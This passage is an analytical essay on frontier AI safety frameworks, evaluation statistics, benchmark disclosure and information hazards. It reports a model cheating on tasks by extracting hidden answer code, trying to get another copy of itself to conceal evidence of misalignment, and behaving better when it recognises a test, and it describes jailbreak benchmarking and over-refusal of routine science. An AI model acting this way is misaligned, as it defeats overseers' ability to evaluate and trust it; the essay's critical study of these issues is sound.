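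The required action must also be precise enough to check. In Karnofsky's fuller version, a determined actor must "reliably fail" to get the advice, and it must be highly unlikely that a terrorist group could steal the weights. Under this version, a developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy or even store the model. To test the first condition, the developer could hire people skilled at getting round a model's refusals, give them a fixed number of hours, and release the model only if none of them extracts a complete set of instructions. This would show only what that team could do in that time. For theft, the developer could list the security controls it must have and let an auditor confirm them, though thieves might find a route the list does not cover. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a related complaint that OpenAI's second framework "isn't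 much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards do not specify a level of assurance.

With all this included, the commitment would fill several pages and few people would read it. The developer should keep Karnofsky's short sentence at the top, since critics can argue that the test no longer serves its purpose only if they know what that purpose is.

### What ten attempts can show

The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, has published results for the kind of network attack used as an example earlier. One model completed the simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version completed it in 6 of 10. If a framework required stronger safeguards for any model that can complete the attack at least half the time, only the later version would appear to meet that threshold, but ten attempts are too few to tell whether either version does.

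If the attempts are independent and the model has a fixed chance of success, a 95% confidence interval gives the range of success rates reasonably compatible with the result. Using the exact binomial method, the interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 attempts and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. Both intervals contain 50%. These results alone also do not establish that the later version is better. If two equally capable versions made 10 attempts each and had nine successes between them, chance would divide the successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time.

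A trigger therefore has to specify who bears the burden of proof. Under a permissive rule, the safeguards apply only if the attempts show, at the usual 5% significance level, that the model succeeds more than half the time, which requires at least nine successes in ten attempts. Under a cautious rule, the safeguards apply unless the attempts show that the model succeeds less than half the time, which requires at most one success. With two to eight successes, the safeguards apply under the cautious rule but not under the permissive one. Both of the Institute's results fall in that range.

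More attempts narrow the interval, but slowly. Thirty successes in 100 attempts would give an interval of about 21% to 40%, which settles the matter because it lies entirely below 50%. Sixty in 100 would give 49.7% to 69.7%, which narrowly fails to settle it because the interval still includes 50%.

Showing that a model almost never succeeds takes a long run of failures. A model with a 5% success rate fails *n* attempts in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% when *n* is 59. A developer therefore needs about 59 attempts without a success to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, and 299 to claim that it is below 1%. Ten straight failures are compatible with a rate as high as 26%. Similarly, demonstrating aviation's one-in-a-billion limit directly would take about three billion flight-hours without a failure. Aircraft engineers instead estimate such risks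 from knowledge of how components fail, and nobody has comparable knowledge about AI models.

Even a 5% success rate may not be reassuring. An attacker who can make 14 independent attempts, with no penalty for failure, has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. A trigger set at "half the time" makes more sense if a failed attempt would alert the defenders. The intervals also cover only chance variation in the test as the engineers ran it. A different harness could change the success rate itself, and a thousand attempts on one simulated network would be weak evidence of performance on another.

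### Two developers' decisions in 2026

In August and September 2026, OpenAI went from stating a finding cautiously to stating it definitely. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a "Critical" model during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model meets this threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal.

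On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level of capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached that view the night before, from internal evaluations and expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to all use of the model as an agent. By 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) was describing preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra as the company's first Critical model.

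Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer serious flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built complete attacks on both.

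None of this shows where the threshold lies. OpenAI did not define how many systems count as "many" or announce a score that would have settled the question, and it based its conclusion on the evidence "all together". Another expert with the same evidence could have argued that success against a browser and an operating system does not meet the threshold as worded. The imprecision caused no obvious harm here, because OpenAI read its rule cautiously and delayed parts of Astra's development and release. A more hurried company could have used the same wording to reach the opposite conclusion.

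Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising the framework after Astra came near the Critical level. Outsiders have most reason to be suspicious of a change at such a moment. They could check whether the two conditions had changed, because OpenAI quoted them on 7 August and again, essentially unchanged, when it made its decision on 1 September.

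The safeguards are harder to judge. In the post that designated Astra as Critical, OpenAI also announced that its protections minimised the risk of severe harm enough to release it. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI had not fixed a required rate in advance, so readers cannot tell whether 91.5% was enough. The same problem arose in November, when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company was holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because more time was needed to meet "our safety standards". The public can see that OpenAI has withheld the model but cannot tell which result would lead to its release.

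In June, Anthropic made a difficult judgement in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements can be true, since a model could give a capable group a great deal of help without enabling it to make a new kind of weapon. It is much less certain that observers with the same evidence would have reached the same conclusion about CB-2.

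Anthropic's threshold for automated research at least contains a number, since AI must compress two years of progress into one. OpenAI's similar threshold is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Observers could still disagree about whether either has been met, because there is no accepted unit of AI progress. One person might measure improvements on benchmarks and another the falling cost of reaching a given level of performance, and they could find different rates of acceleration in the same year. A developer also can't confirm a sustained acceleration until it has been under way for some time, which is late for a trigger meant to bring protections forward.

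### How specific the published frameworks are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the problem extends beyond these cases. The team, from the nonprofit SaferAI, rated the 12 companies that had published frameworks after the Seoul summit. It used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0%, for a framework that did not mention the matter, to 100%. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a commitment such as "we will". One researcher made the initial ratings in the first three areas, another made those in governance, and two more reviewed all the ratings.

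The median score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and NVIDIA (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore did not come from a lack of known methods.

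The weakest area was risk analysis, which includes triggers. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for setting quantitative capability thresholds, and many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help was meaningful. None set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which attackers could get round them. Some companies put numbers on harm. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it did not state what probability of such harm it would accept, so the definition cannot serve as a risk limit.

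These scores measure what the documents promise, so a company that promised a great deal and did nothing would score well. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a provision was present and did not judge its quality, so a precise threshold could earn credit even if it was far too high. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% where SaferAI gave it 21%, partly because AI Lab Watch considered more than the frameworks. SaferAI published the quotation and reasoning behind each of its 780 scores, so readers can find exactly where they disagree. The scores therefore support the limited conclusion that outsiders could not use most of these documents to determine whether a company had kept its promises.

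### When a precise trigger goes stale

Some of this vagueness may be defensible. AI changes quickly, and a precise trigger can stop being useful within months. Once Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, the benchmark could no longer distinguish it from a more capable model, and possible contamination cast doubt on even that score. A precise trigger can also measure the wrong thing from the start. If a framework names one simulated network, a developer may concentrate on that network and overlook a different kind of attack. In the document that contains its criterion, the UK government said that no set of predefined tests was likely to detect every risk reliably, and advised developers to consider unexpected findings and expert forecasts as well.

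If such findings and forecasts can set off the trigger but never cancel it, observers will agree about every case the test catches and argue only about the others. Developers could make those arguments easier to follow by giving the same evidence to several experts separately and publishing how many thought the model had crossed the threshold.

The UK government also recommended buffer thresholds, set low enough that a developer has protections in place before a model reaches the level that matters. OpenAI has moved in the other direction, from four levels in its first framework to only High and Critical in its second. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, concedes that the lower levels arguably did nothing, since every competent model would reach Medium. But it argues that they helped people compare models and think about how dangerous each step was.

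Pistillo proposes a more systematic set of early warnings, which he calls precursory capabilities. These are the component skills a model would need to perform a dangerous task. Tests for a component can be simpler than tests for the whole task, and standards bodies could maintain a common list for all developers. However, the approach would produce false alarms, because a model might have every skill on the list and still be unable to combine them. It would also miss a model that found a way to perform the task that the list does not cover.

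In late November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that all developers share capability thresholds based on perplexity together with other evaluations. Perplexity is a measure of general ability based on how well a model predicts text, and lower values mean better predictions. Two observers with the same model and the same text could calculate it and get the same answer. However, perplexity has no built-in pass mark, and OpenAI did not suggest one. A model's skill at predicting ordinary text also reveals little about whether it can break into a network, so perplexity looks more useful as a screen than as a trigger for particular safeguards.

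A developer will eventually have to replace whatever measure it chooses, and outsiders need to be able to tell whether the change strengthens or weakens its rules. A published revision procedure could require the developer to give its reasons, announce the new version's effective date, and report how its latest model performs under both the old trigger and the new one. OpenAI did something close to this when it published Astra's results on ExploitBench alongside those on the newer test. Such a procedure cannot stop a company from weakening its rules, but it can help outsiders see when that happens. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI put specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework, then left them out of the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capability. Outsiders could make this comparison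 only because xAI had published the draft.

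## What a test must disclose before outsiders can judge it

Even a precise trigger depends on a test score. In 2026, two of OpenAI's models each got very different scores on a single test. One model's scores differed because of how the evaluators treated cheating, and the other's because of the harness.

### One model, several scores

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A 50% time horizon is the estimated time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

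Sol's cheating made the measurement difficult. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

If METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, which is its standard method, Sol's time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably.

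None of these rules is obviously correct. Counting cheating as failure could underrate a model that could have solved the task without cheating, and counting it as success could overrate one that couldn't. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. If a developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours, the whole interval would be below that trigger under METR's standard method, but the estimate would be above it under either of the other two.

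Because METR published all three results, readers who dislike its standard rule can see how another rule would change the result. METR considered none of the figures robust, but still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. Readers can't fully assess that conclusion without those scores. METR also disclosed that a confidentiality agreement required OpenAI to approve the post. It reported that the review changed none of its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

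The choice of harness can matter as much as the scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reported two top scores for Astra on the same day in September, 62.7% and 99.9%. The lower score came from its Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

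The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 percentage points higher than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The run that scored 99.9% was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

Both scores are legitimate, but they measure different things. The Standard harness treats every developer's model alike, so it is suitable for comparisons. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. Confusion starts when someone quotes a score without naming the harness. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave only the 99.9% in its opening summary. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the figure then spread alongside a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the Standard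 harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. The increase on the Standard harness, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large. For a safety trigger, however, the higher Astra score would be more relevant, because an attacker can use whichever harness works best.

### The STREAM checklist

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what a developer should report about a dangerous-capability test. The first version covers benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse, and the team revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six categories, and a report can satisfy each criterion fully, partly or not at all.

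| Category | Criteria | What the report must give | What readers could not judge without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test concerns, what different scores would show, and a sample question | Whether the score has any bearing on the danger |
| Test construction and scoring | 9 | The number and type of questions, the origin of the answer key, who or what marked the answers, and how far markers agreed | Whether the score reflects ability, lucky guesses or bad marking |
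| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards in force, and the prompts, tools and computing limits | Whether a low score means that the model is incapable, refused to answer or had a poor harness |
| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best results, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions | Whether the developer chose an unrepresentative run |
| Baseline | 5 | The scores of human experts and how they worked, or another point of comparison | Whether 60% is a poor result or better than a specialist's |
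| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, forecasts, time allowed for analysis, and disagreements | Whether any result would have led to a different decision |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated marking, so a single test will rarely have to meet more than 23.

The table's first row covers what different scores would show, because a test may be informative in only one direction. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice test on laboratory troubleshooting, which is much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, is strong evidence that a model lacks the dangerous ability. A higher score is only weak evidence of the ability, so the developer would need to test further. Without this explanation, readers of a report that gives a score of 70% would have to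 guess how worried to be. Under STREAM, the developer should also report whether it set these ranges before or after running the test.

Safeguards make a low score harder to interpret. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions may do badly on a test it could otherwise pass, and an attacker who gets past that training will have a more capable model than the score suggests. McCaslin and colleagues therefore want developers to test models both with and without safeguards, and to state how hard they tried to bypass them. Removing the safeguards doesn't always raise the score. On two tests of OpenAI's o1 model, the version with safeguards scored higher, possibly because the extra training that stopped the other version from refusing had damaged its abilities.

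Comparing a model with human experts can make the model look more dangerous than it is, because experts who hurry or don't try hard will score badly. A STREAM report therefore has to state how long the experts had, what resources they could use and how the developer motivated them.

Developers may leave out sensitive details and still receive credit if they give the details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that party. Readers then have to rely on the party's word for those details.

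STREAM grades only the reporting, so a report could satisfy every criterion while describing a bad test, as long as it gave readers enough information to see that the test was bad. Readers also cannot see a test that a developer never mentions. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a newer scheme, addresses this problem more directly by asking developers whether they tested earlier versions of the model without reporting the results, who received which results and when, and what legal or strategic constraints limited publication. The scheme still depends on honest answers, but it is easier to hold a company accountable for a false answer than for silence.

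### What three developers disclosed

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti used STREAM to assess that spring's reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM. The reports predate it, so a gap shows that information was missing, not that a company broke a rule. For most tests, two of the researchers rated the report independently before the whole group settled any differences. They then invited the companies' safety teams to challenge the results.

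Eight of the 23 criteria were fully satisfied by at least one report, another eight were satisfied only partly, and the remaining seven were not satisfied by any report, even in part. These totals count the best result from any report on each criterion, and the documentation for individual tests scored much lower. For its best-documented test, the Claude report at least partly satisfied 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and the Gemini report 5 of 19. The o3 report at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

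The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could tell that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three.

The o3 report gave both o3 and its predecessor, o1, a score of 59% on a virology test, which suggested that OpenAI's models had stopped improving at virology. OpenAI had used a version of the test in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran its recommended version, in which the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation, which was published only after the o3 report came out. Still, someone who read only the report would have missed the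 improvement.

None of the three reports included a sample question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete account of which results would have changed its conclusion. The Claude report, for example, described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but did not show whether they required the model to recall facts or plan a procedure. Reed and colleagues recognise that publishing a sample question could help an attacker or put the question into training data, and that details of elicitation may be commercially valuable. They suggest that developers publish one question with the dangerous parts blacked out and let an independent party vouch for the elicitation.

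The third omission is harder to defend on grounds of secrecy. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark and OpenAI used indicative thresholds internally, but neither stated which combination of results would have changed its overall conclusion. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may prefer to weigh all the evidence together, so they recommend that developers publish an indicative list beforehand and remain free to depart from it. This is weaker than a binding decision rule, but a developer that ignored its own list would at least have to explain why.

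No one appears to have scored 2026 system cards against STREAM. The three reports were among the most detailed of their time, so the industry as a whole probably disclosed less in 2025. Developers may disclose more now, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) shows how much a developer can publish. It covers a fairly small programming model whose weights Meta released. Meta published its settings and prompts, the rate at which models refused to answer, and how scores changed under six system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a question. On a test about human pathogens, the score ranged from 28.9% to 34.0% depending on the prompt. For hacking challenges, the report states that each model had ten 15-minute attempts and passed if any succeeded. Meta also acknowledges that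 it gave the models only basic tools and did not retrain them to remove their refusals, so the results may underestimate what a capable attacker could achieve.

Even this report includes a claim that outsiders can't check. Meta tested whether the model seeks power or resists correction and said it found nothing concerning. It left out the results because it considered the research too immature to interpret, which may be a sensible scientific judgement.

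### When the questions are wrong

A developer can report a test in full without knowing that many of its questions are faulty. Programming benchmarks provide the clearest recent example. In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, because of contamination, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). SWE-bench Pro gives a model problems from real software projects and checks its code with automated tests. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, also adopted it, partly to "ground AI safety discussions" (CAIS, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*).

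OpenAI later audited the replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, which would be roughly 220 of the 731 in the public set. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some tasks were too strict, some too vague and some misleading. In others, the automated tests checked too little, so wrong code could pass. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that human engineers found this last fault in 9.4% of tasks, while OpenAI's AI agents found it in only 4.1%.

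Readers therefore can't correct a score by adding a fixed amount, since some faults lower it and others raise it. In a test of dangerous capabilities, faults that lower the score are more worrying. If 30% of tasks rejected every correct answer, a perfect model would score 70%, and a trigger set at 75% would never apply. OpenAI notes that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety. It listed such measurements among the inputs to decisions under its Preparedness Framework.

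People outside OpenAI found similar problems. In the forum discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a contributor reports checking every task and finding that 15% to 24% could not be solved as written. To pass some tests, a solution had to use the exact class names in the original programmers' code. The contributor told the maintainers and received no reply. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The contributor's estimate differs from OpenAI's, perhaps because "unsolvable" is a narrower category than "broken". Anyone can examine the tasks and judge which estimate is closer.

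Nobody outside Anthropic could do the same for its 33 private questions about biological weapons. FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, shows that a private test can contain just as many faults. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch keeps most of the problems private so that models can't learn the answers, but this also gave most mathematicians no chance to find the errors. OpenAI reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier when it announced Astra. Readers who compare that with scores from before June would be comparing results on different sets of problems.

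These errors are known because OpenAI and Epoch rechecked the questions and published what they found. A developer that relies on a private test of weapons knowledge could hire independent specialists to check a sample of the questions and publish the error rate. Readers would still not see the questions, but they would know roughly how many contain errors.

### What full disclosure cannot fix

A developer can list every elicitation technique it tried, but the list won't show what a better technique would have achieved. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* showed that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high when the harness retained its reasoning and condensed long conversations. The original setup was public because ARC Prize publishes its testing code. OpenAI investigated the low scores because they seemed odd for a model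 that had solved long-standing problems in mathematics.

OpenAI also had a good reason to look, because a higher score on this benchmark makes a model more attractive. In a test of whether a model can help with weapons, the developer hopes for a low score and so may not question one. Detailed disclosure helps here mainly because specialists can notice if the developer left out a known technique. They then need access to the model to find out how much the omission matters.

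Test results can also mislead when models recognise that they are being tested. In September 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. The training reduced the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and further experiments indicated that this awareness made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models recognising tests more often, and might not carry over to ordinary use.

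Newer evidence suggests that the problem has persisted. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as reasoning about the test environment, but did not publish a rate. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher NPR quoted in September 2026, wrote in an open statement that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching. Publishing the entire test would not solve this problem, because readers would learn how the model behaved but not whether it behaved that way because it was being tested.

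METR finds it somewhat reassuring that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, because this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious tendencies. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included Sol's attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. It says evaluators cannot settle the matter with traditional pre-release tests and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. The argument is reasonable, but it means that a good or a bad result could each be interpreted as either reassuring or alarming. A developer should therefore state in advance what evidence would distinguish a model that has improved from one that has learned to hide its misbehaviour.

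Simulated networks also still differ from real ones. Meta notes its hacking challenges did not include a realistic company network with defenders who respond to an attack. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex. A test of several agents working together has more sources of variation than a test of one model answering questions.

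These statements come from people who make or study evaluations, some of whom depend on developers for access to models. All of them see some value in the tests. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, told NPR that the results are among the best evidence available about a model's safety. Mallen said there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

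Outsiders could learn how far to trust such evidence if developers made predictions and checked them. STREAM asks a developer to estimate how much a model's performance might improve in the three to six months after release as people find better techniques, and when the model family might reach its next threshold. It doesn't ask for predictions about misuse or accidents, though a developer could add those. If the developer published the outcomes beside the predictions in its next system card, readers could see how often its tests had led to wrong predictions.

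## What publishing a test can give away

The more of a test a developer publishes, the better outsiders can judge it, but publication can also help attackers and make later scores less reliable. Suppose the developer in the earlier example released everything about its network-attack test. The tasks and the model's successful runs might teach someone how to carry out part of an attack. Attackers would also learn which model to use from the scores, and how to set it up from the description of the harness. Other developers could train their next models on the tasks, either deliberately or by collecting them from the web with other data. Later scores would then partly reflect how well a model remembered the test.

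Secrecy can reduce all three harms, but it leaves the public with only an assurance to rely on. How much has to stay secret depends on which harm the developer is trying to prevent.

### Dangerous questions and revealing results

The first two harms are information hazards, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines as risks that arise from spreading true information. One of his categories is the data hazard, in which specific content is dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. A test question that contained a working step of a dangerous procedure would be a data hazard, and so would a model's correct answer to a question that was harmless in itself.

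An attention hazard arises when somebody points out which ideas are worth pursuing, even if the ideas are already known. Bostrom reasons that an adversary has to search countless ways to do harm for a promising one, and that learning what worries the experts speeds up the search. A ranking of models by how often they answer dangerous questions has a similar effect, because it shows a reader which models to ask even though it contains no dangerous answers. Bostrom also observes that concealment can attract attention, because an adversary who notices it may conclude that the secret is valuable.

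### What counts as already public

Authors who withhold part of a test usually have to decide whether releasing it would add to what people can already find. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) faced this decision in *ABC-Bench*, which presents three biology tasks for AI agents. Major developers use these tasks to test their models. The agents must design DNA fragments that fit together, write code for a laboratory robot that assembles them, and disguise a DNA sequence so that suppliers' safety screening does not recognise it. The paper describes all three tasks and their scoring criteria but omits the prompt for the third.

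In defence of publishing the rest, Liu and colleagues write that the tasks test capabilities "already documented in public literature". This is true of the first two, but they report elsewhere that no published protocol exists for the third, and they suggest that models scored lower on it because it requires new ideas. Their statement is therefore too broad, but leaving out the third task's prompt fits the principle behind it. They had also worded that prompt to hide its purpose, so publishing it could have helped people get past a model's refusals.

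*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) withholds more than this principle requires. It contains 107 tasks, of which 61 are routine analyses adapted from published research and 46 are invented scenarios with a concealed hazard. The paper publishes one example of each kind and restricts access to the full set, citing accepted practice in biosecurity research. Since every routine task refers to a published study, the argument from public literature seems to allow the release of many more routine tasks.

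Withholding the routine tasks makes the benchmark's main finding harder to check. Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of model and harness, and nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. A developer accused of obstructing legitimate science might reply that some of the routine tasks deserved a refusal. Wintermute and colleagues say these tasks are not perfectly safe, and readers who have seen only one of the 61 cannot judge whether the developer is right.

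The principle is harder to apply when every piece is public but the collection is not. MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, measures how well models withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent 264 hazardous requests to eight models, then rewrote the requests with known jailbreak techniques and sent them again. The share of unsafe responses rose from about 11% to 19%. All the techniques came from published research, practitioners' reports or community submissions, so an attacker could in principle have found them. The team still kept its selection, the rewritten prompts and the code secret. Publishing them would have given attackers working copies of techniques that experts had chosen as representative, saving them much of the searching and testing.

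Public information can also be of little use to most people. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology problems to people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some could use AI models and others had only the internet. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with the models. The internet group answered most problems wrongly even though they could search much of the published literature that test authors appeal to.

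The study did not measure what releasing a test would add, but it suggests that authors should ask what the release would let a reader do that the reader could not do before. This is a stricter standard than asking whether the facts appear in print. By this standard, a question with a fully worked answer might be too dangerous to publish even if every fact in it came from a journal.

### Grading the model's answers by danger

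Authors also have to decide what to do with the models' responses, since a fairly abstract question can produce a detailed answer. *BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) collected 2,400 responses from five AI systems to requests for restricted biomedical knowledge. It graded each response 0 for a refusal, 1 for general concepts, 2 for some technical details or 3 for a complete workflow.

Zhu and colleagues' release plan has two tiers. Anyone can see the risk categories, abstract descriptions of the 24 scenarios, prompt templates with the sensitive parts removed, the grading rubric, the scoring code and the aggregate results. Researchers who want the full prompts or the most detailed responses must apply, stating their purpose, institution and how they will handle the data, and might be given only the part they need. For each item, Zhu and colleagues ask whether its value for evaluation or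 auditing outweighs the added risk of misuse from wider release.

This plan generally allows responses at levels 0 and 1 to be shared after routine screening, may require redactions at level 2, and keeps complete level 3 responses out of the public release. The published percentages imply that about 57 of the 2,400 responses reached level 3 and about 800 stopped at level 2, so nearly two thirds should need little or no editing.

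Zhu and colleagues can also release the grades without the text, which lets others recompute the percentages but not check whether the grades are right. Two people regraded 250 responses, chosen to include difficult cases. Of the responses that the scoring software had placed at level 2 or above, about 15% belonged lower. Readers would need the responses to find such errors, so the controlled tier has to be open to people who might disagree with Zhu and colleagues.

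### Naming the weakest model

Published results can show how models responded to a prompt even when the prompt itself is withheld. Liu and colleagues published the scores and refusal rates for their third task, so readers can see which models refused every time and which attempted it.

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, published this kind of information as their main result. They tested whether 52 models refuse 398 requests for high-risk biological information and answer 144 legitimate ones. Refusal rates for the high-risk requests ranged from under 6% to over 96%. They share their data on request with organisations that have a record in AI safety research, and offer the benchmark to developers for testing before release. But the results are public and a tracker names the models, so anyone can look up the most permissive one.

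The paper's figures suggest that this gives little help to an attacker who will take an answer from any model. The most permissive model answered 379 of the 398 high-risk requests, and combining it with five others raised the total only to 388. Many other models refused fewer than 30% of the requests, so the attacker would have found one of them after a few attempts anyway. The ranking is more useful to someone who wants answers from the most capable models. When Marshall and colleagues retested four leading models in July, combining three of them produced noticeably more answers than using one of the three alone. They graded only whether a model gave the substance a user had asked for, so some of the answers may be wrong.

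Marshall and colleagues hope that the tracker will put pressure on developers. It shows refusals of dangerous requests beside answers to legitimate ones, so a developer cannot look good by refusing everything. The results do not yet show a general improvement. Between May and July, one of the four retested models gained 28 percentage points on refusals, one held steady, and the other two lost 12 and 15 points, with no evidence that the tracker caused any of these changes.

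They did conceal the identity of one theme, which the paper gives only as a code. This theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the high-risk requests that the four most cautious models answered, and most of the 52 models answered every request on it. Using a code seems sensible because readers can learn how serious the gap is without knowing where it lies, and developers can get access to the benchmark and fix the gap. But as Bostrom's warning implies, attackers can also learn from the code that there is something to look for.

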